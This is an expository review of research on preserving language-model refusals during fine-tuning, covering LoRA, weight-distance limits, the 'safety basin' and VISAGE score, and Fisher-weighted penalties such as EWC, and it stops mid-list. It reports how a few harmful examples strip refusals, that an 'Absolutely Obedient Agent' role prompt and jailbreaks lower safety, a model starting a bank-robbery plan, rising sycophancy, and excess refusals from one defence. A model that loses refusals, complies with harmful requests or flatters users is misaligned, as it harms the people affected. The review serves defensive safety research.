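# Weight-Space Geometry and the Preservation of Safety During Fine-Tuning

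## Safety training, fine-tuning and the question about weights

A large language model computes its answers using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model first on a large amount of text, then on examples and feedback that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Researchers studying weight-space geometry ask whether the weight settings that produce safe behaviour form an identifiable region among all possible settings, and whether fine-tuning can keep the weights inside it.

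Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of refusal behavior in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The released model complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful test requests. The team then trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After this training, three runs that differed only in their random seed complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of the same requests. One of the fine-tuned models began a numbered plan when asked how to rob a bank, a request the released model had declined. Training for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instead left compliance at 0.3%.

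The team made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, all on harmless data, and compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. In every one, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Fine-tuning had weakened the link between this distinction and refusal without erasing the distinction itself. It is therefore at least plausible that a well-placed restriction on the weights could prevent the damage.

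### Weights, gradient descent and LoRA

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so a model is a point in it, and training moves the point. A loss function measures how improbable the desired text is under the model. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This rule does not protect the results of earlier training, so a weight on which refusals depend will move whenever moving it lowers the current loss.

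The first stage produces the base model. Alignment training turns it into an aligned model, either by training it to imitate good answers, including refusals, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model, whose weights are θ₀, and adds an update Δθ. The part of the update that changes a single weight matrix W is ΔW.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

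```
output = W x + B A x
```

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA could reduce the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000. B normally starts at zero, so training begins at θ₀, and the user can add BA into W afterwards (*BaLoRA*, 2026). LoRA therefore moves a model through the same weight space as full fine-tuning, but restricts the form of the updates. This restriction saves memory but was not meant to protect refusals. All the Alpaca runs described above used LoRA. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights on Alpaca instead, compliance reached 74% to 83%.

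### From a limit on behaviour to a limit on weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, state the aim as a constrained optimisation problem. In the notation used here:

```
minimise over Δθ:   L_task(θ₀ + Δθ)
subject to:         L_safe(θ₀ + Δθ) ≤ L_safe(θ₀) + ε
```

L_task is the loss on the user's data, L_safe is the loss on a set of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and ε is the largest acceptable increase in L_safe. A trainer can try to limit this increase directly by mixing safety examples into the user's data. This requires suitable examples, and the developer's original ones may not be public.

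The geometric methods replace the limit on safety loss with a limit on the weights. The simplest version requires the fine-tuned model's weights to stay within a distance r of the aligned model's, ‖Δθ‖ ≤ r. Checking this takes only arithmetic on the weights and no safety examples. Other versions restrict the direction of the update, hold chosen weights fixed, or average the fine-tuned model with a safer one afterwards.

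The weights determine what a model computes, so position in weight space always predicts behaviour in a trivial sense. The methods also need the safe region to be simple enough to describe without testing every point in it, and to contain models that do the user's task well.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, work out when limiting the distance the weights move is enough to preserve safety. If the safety loss changes by at most K times the distance moved within a ball of radius r around the starting weights, then no model in the ball has a safety loss more than K × r above the starting value. The bound is easy to derive, but K is a worst case over every direction, so a single bad direction makes it large. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found a region around the starting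 weights, which they call the safety basin, where small random changes leave refusals almost intact. However, random changes are evidence about typical directions, not the worst one.

Chen and colleagues also tried a distance penalty on Llama-2-7B. It kept the alignment loss low but reduced performance on the new task more than mixing in alignment data did. The "alignment" data in this experiment were general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, so the result is about how well the model retained earlier instruction training and is only indirect evidence about refusals.

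### Directions, rank and projection

A ball allows equal movement in every direction, but most of the methods are designed to be more selective. A direction in weight space is a pattern of relative changes to the weights, regardless of their overall size. Two directions are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero, so moving along one produces no movement along the other.

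Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces that are orthogonal to one another. Each piece picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends the result out along one direction. Here is an update to a matrix with two rows and two columns, split in this way:

```
   ΔW           P            Q
| 3  1 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  |  1  -1 |
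| 1  3 |     | 2  2 |     | -1   1 |
```

ΔW turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4). This output comes entirely from P, whose singular value is 4. ΔW turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), which comes from Q, whose singular value is 2. The products of corresponding entries of P and Q are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which sum to zero, so the pieces are orthogonal. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a nonzero singular value, so ΔW has rank two and P alone has rank one. P is the column (2, 2) multiplied by the row (1, 1), which is the form BA that LoRA can learn with one column in B and one row in A. LoRA at that setting could not produce all of ΔW.

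Projection splits an update into a part inside a chosen subspace (all the combinations of some set of directions) and a part perpendicular to it, and keeps one of them. Suppose that inputs along (1, 1) are typical of harmful requests. Projecting P out of the update leaves Q, which turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the layer responds to those inputs exactly as it did before fine-tuning. This removes 16 of the 20 units of the update's squared length (the sum of its squared entries), along with whatever P contributed to the user's task. A method that treats the direction of P as safe would instead keep P and discard Q. For a single direction s and an update g, the part of g along s is (g·s / ‖s‖²) s, where g·s is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

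The choice of coordinates matters as well. An update could still contain some of P even if we held the top-left entry of the matrix fixed. Kim and colleagues likewise point out that in real models, if safety information is spread over many entries, fine-tuning can still overwrite the entries that aren't frozen.

With billions of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are parallel. Peng and colleagues use a formula that puts it at typically about √(2/πn) for random directions in n dimensions, or roughly 0.000009 for eight billion weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) infer that if safety depends on d directions, a random fine-tuning update should put only about d/n of its squared length among them. With a thousand such directions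 in an eight-billion-weight model, that is one part in eight million.

By this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should leave refusals unchanged, but it did not in 84 of the 138 models of Cao and colleagues. Real updates may not be random with respect to safety, or safety may depend on far more than a few directions. If updates repeatedly overlap with a small safety-sensitive subspace, projection can remove the overlap with little harm to the task. But if safety is spread widely, removing everything that affects it also removes much of what the task needs.

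### What the data contain and who runs the training

Benign fine-tuning uses only harmless data, contaminated fine-tuning mixes in some harmful examples, and harmful fine-tuning uses only harmful examples. Studies usually report both the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful prompts the model answers instead of refusing, and utility, which is the model's performance on the task the user is training it for.

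Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, aligned a Llama-2-7B base model themselves and then fine-tuned it on three tasks, with and without contamination:

| Task | ASR, benign data | ASR, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Writing Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Fine-tuning on very little data can undermine a model's safeguards if all of the data is harmful. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten examples did this to both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat.

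A defence that works on benign data may fail on contaminated data, because harmful examples directly reward the behaviour the defence is meant to prevent. When a model is fine-tuned on mathematics problems, lost refusals are only a side effect, since solving the problems doesn't require answering questions about bombs. Preventing that loss need not, in principle, make the model any worse at mathematics. One method in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues checks each training step against stored safety examples and projects out the part that would raise the loss on them. Its attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.6% on benign data, but between 6.8% and 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

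Even for benign data, studies disagree about how much fine-tuning reduces safety. Training on GSM8K did no harm to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but it raised ASR to 66.0% in the Llama-2 model that Alssum and colleagues had aligned themselves with only 10,000 examples. That limited alignment may not fully explain the difference, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after GSM8K training, though less than after harmful fine-tuning. The length of training, its settings and how answers were scored probably all contribute.

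A constraint also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the company runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The company controls everything except the data, so it can impose any limit on the weights. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone who downloads the weights can run ordinary gradient descent on them without the constraint.

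For open models, these methods protect only users who want protection, though that group may be large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that fine-tuning has made their models less safe.

### How studies score safety

Searching for refusal phrases is the way to compute ASR that takes the least computation. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer does not begin with a phrase from a fixed list. Peng and colleagues also used keywords, citing a user study in which keywords and GPT-4 flagged much the same answers. However, the method can be badly wrong. When Peng and colleagues gave the Llama-2 base model harmful requests in the chat format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the keyword detector counted this as a refusal.

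Many studies use a second language model as judge. Some judges are purpose-built classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, while others are general models given written criteria. The judge may give a yes-or-no verdict or grade each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). Studies that use grades report the mean or the share of fives, and neither figure is interchangeable with a keyword ASR. Cao and colleagues ran two judges, which agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent.

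A fine-tuned model's fluency can affect its measured safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions answered many of them with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can respond to a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. In the smallest model, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. A gap of a few points between defences tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

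A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses too much. In Alssum and colleagues' contaminated coding runs, Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data, cut ASR from 86.9% to 1.2%. But the model also refused 23.5% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 0.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of this literature measures refusal, which is only part of alignment. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of separate skills, including refusal, medical accuracy and factual correctness, any of which can degrade while the others hold. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which extra safety training made models look aligned in chat, though they still misbehaved when acting as agents. It also cites a finding that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions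 weakened models' resistance to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A region of weight space that preserves refusal may therefore preserve none of these other properties.

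## The safety basin: what random changes to the weights show

The idea that safe behaviour occupies a region of weight space comes mostly from Peng and colleagues, who measured how far an aligned model's weights can change before it stops refusing harmful requests. They first tested models on the straight line between the weights of the Llama-2-7B base model and those of Llama-2-7B-chat, its aligned version. Models near the chat model on this line were just as safe, even though fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo the alignment. They then tested whether safety also held steady in random directions and in other models.

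### Random directions and the edge of the basin

They tested four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model trained from the Llama-2 base. For each one they drew a random number for every weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which gives a random direction d. They then rescaled d layer by layer and moved the model along it:

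```
d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖      for each layer i
f(α) = S(θ + α d̂)
```

S is the ASR and α sets the size of the change. If a layer's weights have length 50, α = 0.1 adds a random change of length 5. Without the rescaling, noise of a fixed size could swamp a layer with small weights and hardly affect one with large weights, so the curves of different models would not be comparable.

The team divided each direction into 20 steps. At each step, they gave the altered model the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, and used a keyword search to count the answers that contained no refusal. They also varied the weights along two random directions at once, which gives a surface instead of a curve.

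In all four models, the ASR stayed at about its starting level near the original weights, then rose sharply over a short distance until the model had lost its safety completely. The flat region is the safety basin. Its width and depth differed between models, and Peng and colleagues found a wider one in Llama-2-13B-chat than in the 7B version. The basin shape persisted when they judged responses with Llama Guard 2 instead of keywords, and when they switched to a test set of prompts covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

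A high ASR can mean that a model gives dangerous help or that it no longer produces sensible text, because a keyword search finds no refusal in gibberish either. (Llama Guard may not settle the matter, given its habit of marking meaningless replies as unsafe.) The team published sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat along one random direction, which help to separate the two cases:

| α | A sum about a start-up's spending | A request for a tutorial on spreading computer viruses |
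|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complied |
| 0 | Correct | Refused |
| 0.25 | Called the question unclear | Refused |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At α = −0.25 the model could still do arithmetic but had stopped refusing. Perplexity, which is low when a model's text is fluent, stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. There is therefore a range of α in which the model is fluent but unsafe, so the edge of the basin isn't simply the point where the model breaks down. The outermost part of each curve, however, probably reflects breakdown more than danger.

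### VISAGE, a score for the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduced each curve to one number, which they named VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

```
VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR) for α between −0.5 and 0.5,
         counting only points where ASR is below 100
```

They averaged the result over three random directions, having found that three gave nearly the same answer as eight. The second line of the definition matters more than it may seem to. Here are two invented models, with an ASR for each of 11 values of α:

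| α | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Model A has five points below 100, with safety margins of 60, 100, 100, 100 and 60, so its VISAGE is 420 / 5 = 84. Model B has nine such points, and its VISAGE is 820 / 9, or about 91. The flat part of B's basin is three times as wide as A's, but its score is only about 7 higher. Averaging over all 11 values would have given 38 for A and 75 for B. If both basins had vertical walls, both models would score 100 however wide the basins were.

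VISAGE therefore mainly measures depth. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. This is a little awkward for a score meant to indicate how much movement a model can tolerate.

On the real models the scores were 90.40 for Llama-3, 85.32 for Llama-2, 82.04 for Mistral and 77.37 for Vicuna.

### Does the score predict the damage from fine-tuning?

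Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models, adjusting all the weights, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. In a further run they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones. The ASR on all 520 AdvBench prompts was as follows:

| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
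| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.2% |

On the smaller set of 80 prompts, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 90%. Both models stayed at least as safe as before when fine-tuned on the mixed data, even with ten passes through the data instead of five.

Llama-2 has the higher VISAGE and a slightly lower ASR in every column. The team concluded that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning a model before anyone fine-tunes it, but two models are weak evidence for that conclusion.

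Both models failed almost completely, and the gap between them was four points after ten examples and little more than one after a hundred. With only two models to rank, chance would give the right order half the time. Ranking them by their ASR before fine-tuning also gives the right order, without computing a landscape. The paper reports Vicuna's VISAGE as 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another. That difference is about a third of the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2, even using the Vicuna score that makes the gap larger.

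Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a second comparison in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, though they didn't set out to test the score. They measured VISAGE at 78.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so Qwen should have stayed safer during fine-tuning. But when they trained both models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, Qwen's ASR rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, while Llama's rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. Qwen also had the higher ASR after training on the examples with the largest gradients (18.4% against 15.1%) and on those with moderate gradients (5.8% against 4.9%).

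The order reversed in a longer experiment that fine-tuned the models with LoRA on four harmless tasks in turn. Qwen averaged 36.7% and Llama 44.2%, as VISAGE would suggest, but the results varied a lot. Bach and colleagues also set the range of α separately for each model, so their scores may not be strictly comparable between models. Together, these results suggest that VISAGE is a weak predictor at best.

 

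The VISAGE score is more useful for describing a model after training. Within each of the two models, the Dolly run with the lowest VISAGE score also had the highest ASR. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the score this way to compare methods of repairing a fine-tuned Qwen model, and the best method scored 56.1.

### The basin depends on the prompt

A model's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, and most chat models receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Peng and colleagues measured VISAGE again with different system prompts. One was empty, another told the model that it was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and a third was Llama-2's own prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

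| Model | Default prompt | Llama-2's prompt | Obedient role | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | none exists | 90.40 | 78.40 | 81.10 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 | 56.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 | 73.56 |

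Removing the prompt from the older Mistral model cut its score from 74.11 to 20.78 with no change to the weights. The team state that Llama-2's prompt improves safety in every model, but in their figures it lowers the score of the newer Mistral model by about eight points and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 by about two.

The ranking of models changes too. Llama-3 came first partly because the team tested it with Llama-2's prompt. With no prompt it scores 81.10, below the default scores of Llama-2 and the newer Mistral. When no model has a prompt, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores higher than that Mistral model.

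Without a system prompt, Vicuna-7B-v1.5's original weights were at a local peak of ASR, so some small random changes made the model safer. The result was similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Of six known to work on Llama-2-7B-chat, four still worked on the unaltered model, and some slightly perturbed versions resisted them better. Six prompts is a very small sample, but the result makes sense, since an attacker who tunes a prompt against one exact set of weights has no reason to expect it to work on nearby weights.

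So the basin depends on the weights, the system prompt and the type of request together. If a company measures the basin with its own system prompt and keeps a customer's fine-tuned model inside it, the company still can't be sure the model will stay safe when the customer deletes that prompt.

### Do capabilities have basins as well?

Peng and colleagues believed that the basin shape was specific to safety. They moved Llama-2-7B-chat's weights along one random direction and tested the model on abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scores changed gradually, and the curves differed between subjects. The model's algebra score at α = 0.2 matched its best score in that subject, and its foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights.

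Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) later reached the opposite conclusion from Peng and colleagues in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, since retitled *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found that pretraining creates a large basin of basic capability, and that later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. Performance is nearly constant within a basin and collapses outside it. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of metric.

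That explanation is plausible. A model that guesses on a four-option test still gets about 25%, and on a hard subject a small model may start not far above this, which leaves little room for a sharp drop. ASR, by contrast, can range from 0% to 100%. Peng and colleagues' perplexity measurements also look somewhat like a basin, since fluency holds up and then fails towards the ends of the range. In their sample answers, the altered model at α = −0.25 could still do arithmetic but no longer refused, while at α = 0.25 it still refused but had trouble with the arithmetic. One question of each kind is weak evidence, but the answers fit the idea that separate skills have overlapping regions better than the idea that only safety has a basin.

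If Chen, Dong and colleagues are right, the basin is weaker evidence that safety has a special place in weight space, because large networks may retain anything they have learned well despite a good deal of random noise in their weights.

### Random directions and the direction of training

Fine-tuning does not move a model's weights at random. Peng and colleagues found that the path of a fine-tuning run is almost orthogonal to any random direction, so a plot of their landscape along random directions would show the model hardly moving. They therefore plotted the landscape along the line from the original weights to the final fine-tuned weights, and on this line the model did leave the safe region.

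The original model refuses and the fine-tuned one complies, so ASR has to rise somewhere on the line between them. Calling that point the edge of the basin describes the loss of safety without explaining it. The claim that a model remains safe as long as it stays inside the basin has the same problem. Bach and colleagues define the basin as all the points with ASR below some threshold that connect to the aligned model, so the claim is true by definition in any landscape. It becomes informative only when someone can locate the boundary in advance, but changing the weights in random directions locates it in places where training doesn't go.

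In the earlier example, a thousand of eight billion directions are relevant to safety. One eight-millionth of a random change's squared length falls in those directions, so its length there is about 1/2,800 of the total. If the damage depends on how far the model moves within those directions, a random step could be about 2,800 times as long as a step taken entirely within them before doing the same damage. We should therefore expect a wide basin in random directions even if safety is extremely fragile in a few.

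Chen, Dong and colleagues study both random directions and the worst-case direction, in which performance falls fastest. They find that the basin is wide in most directions but performance drops steeply in the worst one, and that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction close to the worst. *AsFT* (2025) also reports that tolerance to weight changes varies greatly with direction, and calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin". Springer and colleagues argue that a training path that starts out harmless may later curve towards the sensitive directions.

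### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Chen, Dong and colleagues also compared the size of the basin with how far fine-tuning moves the model. They put the basin's radius at about 251. Training on AdvBench moved the model by 0.071, about 1/3,500 of the radius. Training on the harmless Alpaca data moved it by 0.25 to 3.14, at most about 1/80 of the radius.

They argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier capabilities as long as it stays inside the basin for random directions. This looks doubtful for refusals. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Alpaca training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with at least a third of harmful requests. Their model and training settings differed from those used here, and their update may have been larger, but it would have had to be about eighty times as large as the largest Alpaca update measured here to reach a comparable radius.

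Chen, Dong and colleagues do have a theoretical result that covers every direction, including the worst. It concerns a smoothed model, whose performance is the average over many copies of the weights with Gaussian noise added. If J is performance on a scale from 0 to 1, J_σ is its average under noise of standard deviation σ, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, bounds of this kind take the form:

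```
J_σ(θ₀ + Δθ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(J_σ(θ₀)) − ‖Δθ‖ / σ )
```

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and fine-tuning shifts the centre of the cloud. When the shift is small compared with σ, whatever its direction, the old and new clouds contain mostly the same models, so their average performance cannot differ much. If average performance starts at 99%, the bound guarantees at least 91% after a shift of σ, 63% after 2σ and 25% after 3σ.

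The guarantee weakens quickly with distance because σ is small. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n weights has a typical length of σ√n, so a radius of 251 in a model with seven billion weights corresponds to a σ of about 0.003. The guarantee therefore falls to 63% at a distance of 0.006, and it is practically zero at 0.071, the length of the AdvBench update (about 24σ). The guarantee also applies to the average of the noisy copies, whereas users normally run the fine-tuned model itself.

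Enlarging the basin would raise σ and strengthen the guarantee, but σ would have to grow more than tenfold before the bound became informative for even the AdvBench update. A rule that kept fine-tuned models within the measured radius of 251 would have allowed all of these updates, including the harmful one.

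## Penalties weighted by Fisher information

A Fisher-weighted penalty replaces a uniform limit on distance. It penalizes weight changes more heavily in the directions where the model's outputs change fastest. The trainer measures this sensitivity at the aligned model, before fine-tuning, and adds the penalty to the task loss.

### What the Fisher matrix measures

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and g for the gradient of log π(y|x). Springer and colleagues define the Fisher information matrix for a safety skill as an average over prompts that test the skill and over the answers that the model itself would give:

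```
F = average of g gᵀ,   with g taken at the aligned weights θ₀
```

F has one row and one column for each weight. Its diagonal entry Fᵢ is the average squared gradient for weight i. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the gradients for two different weights.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved. It is the average, over the original model's answers, of the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the new one. It is zero only if both models give every answer the same probability. For a small update, expanding the new model's log-probability to second order gives:

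```
KL ≈ − average(g)·Δθ − ½ Δθᵀ average(H) Δθ
```

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. The average of g is zero, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one and any rise must come with an equal fall elsewhere. For the same reason, the average of H is −F. This leaves:

```
KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ
```

The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the update's length, so it is negligible for small updates but can be serious for larger ones. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), otherwise complying. Its F is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 when p is 99%. Lowering θ by 0.5 from that point reduces the refusal rate to 98.4%, and the formula gives a KL of 0.0012 when the true value is 0.0015. Lowering θ by 4.6 instead reduces the refusal rate to 50%, and the formula gives 0.10 when the true value is 0.64. F has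 risen to 0.25 by then, but most penalties still use the original F.

KL also differs from lost safety, since it rises if the model rewords its refusals or even becomes safer. Springer and colleagues equate the two by assuming that the aligned model already gives exactly the answers its developer wants. Without that assumption, the safety loss can have a nonzero slope at θ₀, so a small step can raise it in proportion to the step's length rather than its square.

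### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this sensitivity into a training penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They wanted a network to learn a new task B without forgetting an old task A, and started from Bayes' rule:

```
log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)
```

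The term log p(B | θ) is minus the loss on the new task, and log p(B) does not depend on the weights. The old data therefore matter only through p(θ | A), which is the probability of each weight setting given those data. No one can compute this distribution exactly for a large network. The team approximated it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights θ*, in which Fᵢ sets how tightly the distribution confines weight i. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the loss becomes:

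```
L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²
```

When the aim is to preserve safety, task A is refusing harmful requests, L_B is the loss on the user's data, and θ* is the aligned model. λ sets how much the old task counts. The team compare the penalty to springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. They kept only the diagonal of F because the full matrix is far too large, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model of eight billion weights. The diagonal has eight billion entries, and a trainer can compute it from ordinary gradients.

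In a small example, two weights start at 0, and the task loss for each is ½(θᵢ − 1)², which is lowest at θᵢ = 1. Safety is much more sensitive to the first weight than to the second, with Fisher values F = (100, 1), and the penalty strength λ is 1. Each weight stops where the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel, at θᵢ = 1/(1 + λFᵢ).

| Penalty | θ₁ | θ₂ | Safety loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
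| None | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Unweighted (F = 1 for both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| EWC | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Unweighted, about 19 times stronger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

EWC has the higher task loss when both penalties have λ = 1, but the last two rows give a fairer comparison because their safety loss is the same. In those rows, EWC reduces the task loss from its starting value of 1 to 0.62, while the unweighted penalty reduces it only to 0.90.

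Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. An unweighted penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly, whereas EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated this work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and found that it slows new learning slightly.

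The advantage is smaller in language models. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained BERT, an early language model, to check claims against Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on about 700 examples designed to correct a bias. Accuracy on the original task fell from 86.9% to 78.8% with no penalty, to 79.9% with an unweighted penalty, and to 82.2% with EWC. EWC prevented about two-fifths of the forgetting, but accuracy on the new examples was two points lower with EWC than without it (85.1% against 87.1%).

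Thorne and Vlachos also used a common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, which takes gradients for the correct answers in a dataset rather than for answers sampled from the model. This can greatly underestimate F for refusals. In the one-weight model above, if every example in the data is a refusal, the squared gradient is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, which is 1/99 of the true F. A larger λ can correct an underestimate by a constant factor, but here the factor is largest for the refusals that the model gives most confidently.

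EWC is still used. For example, *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a robot-navigation model that learns to stop before collisions while an EWC penalty protects the social behaviour it learned earlier.

### What a diagonal matrix misses

In the two-weight example, the sensitive direction lay exactly along one weight. Suppose instead that it lies at 45 degrees, along (1, 1), with the same sensitivities of 100 along it and 1 across it. The Fisher matrix is then:

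```
F = | 50.5  49.5 |
    | 49.5  50.5 |
```

EWC keeps only the two diagonal entries, both 50.5, so it estimates the safety loss from moving both weights to 1 as 50.5, when the true loss is 100. If the sensitive direction is instead (1, −1), the off-diagonal entries become −49.5 and the true loss from the same move is only 1. The diagonal is the same in both cases, so EWC stops both weights at 0.019 in each. This is needlessly restrictive in the second case, where a penalty using the full matrix would let both weights reach 0.5. The task loss and safety loss would then each be 0.25, whereas EWC leaves the task loss at 0.96.

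The error can be much larger in a real model. If a sensitive direction is spread evenly over n weights, each diagonal entry contains only 1/n of the sensitivity, so EWC's penalty for moving along that direction is n times too small. Raising λ by a factor of n would correct this, but it would also restrict every other combination of those weights, including harmless ones that the task may need. LoRA routinely makes coordinated changes to many weights, since each rank-one piece of its update usually alters a whole matrix.

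### EWC against replay and merging

Alssum and colleagues tested EWC on refusals directly. They fine-tuned their own aligned Llama-2 model on harmless mathematics, film-review and coding data, using LoRA at rank 8. They compared EWC with several other methods for preventing forgetting:

- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety prompts along with the aligned model's raw scores for each possible next token, and penalises changes in those scores throughout training.
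- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last hidden layer on the user's own data.
- MagMax merges the alignment update and the task update after training.
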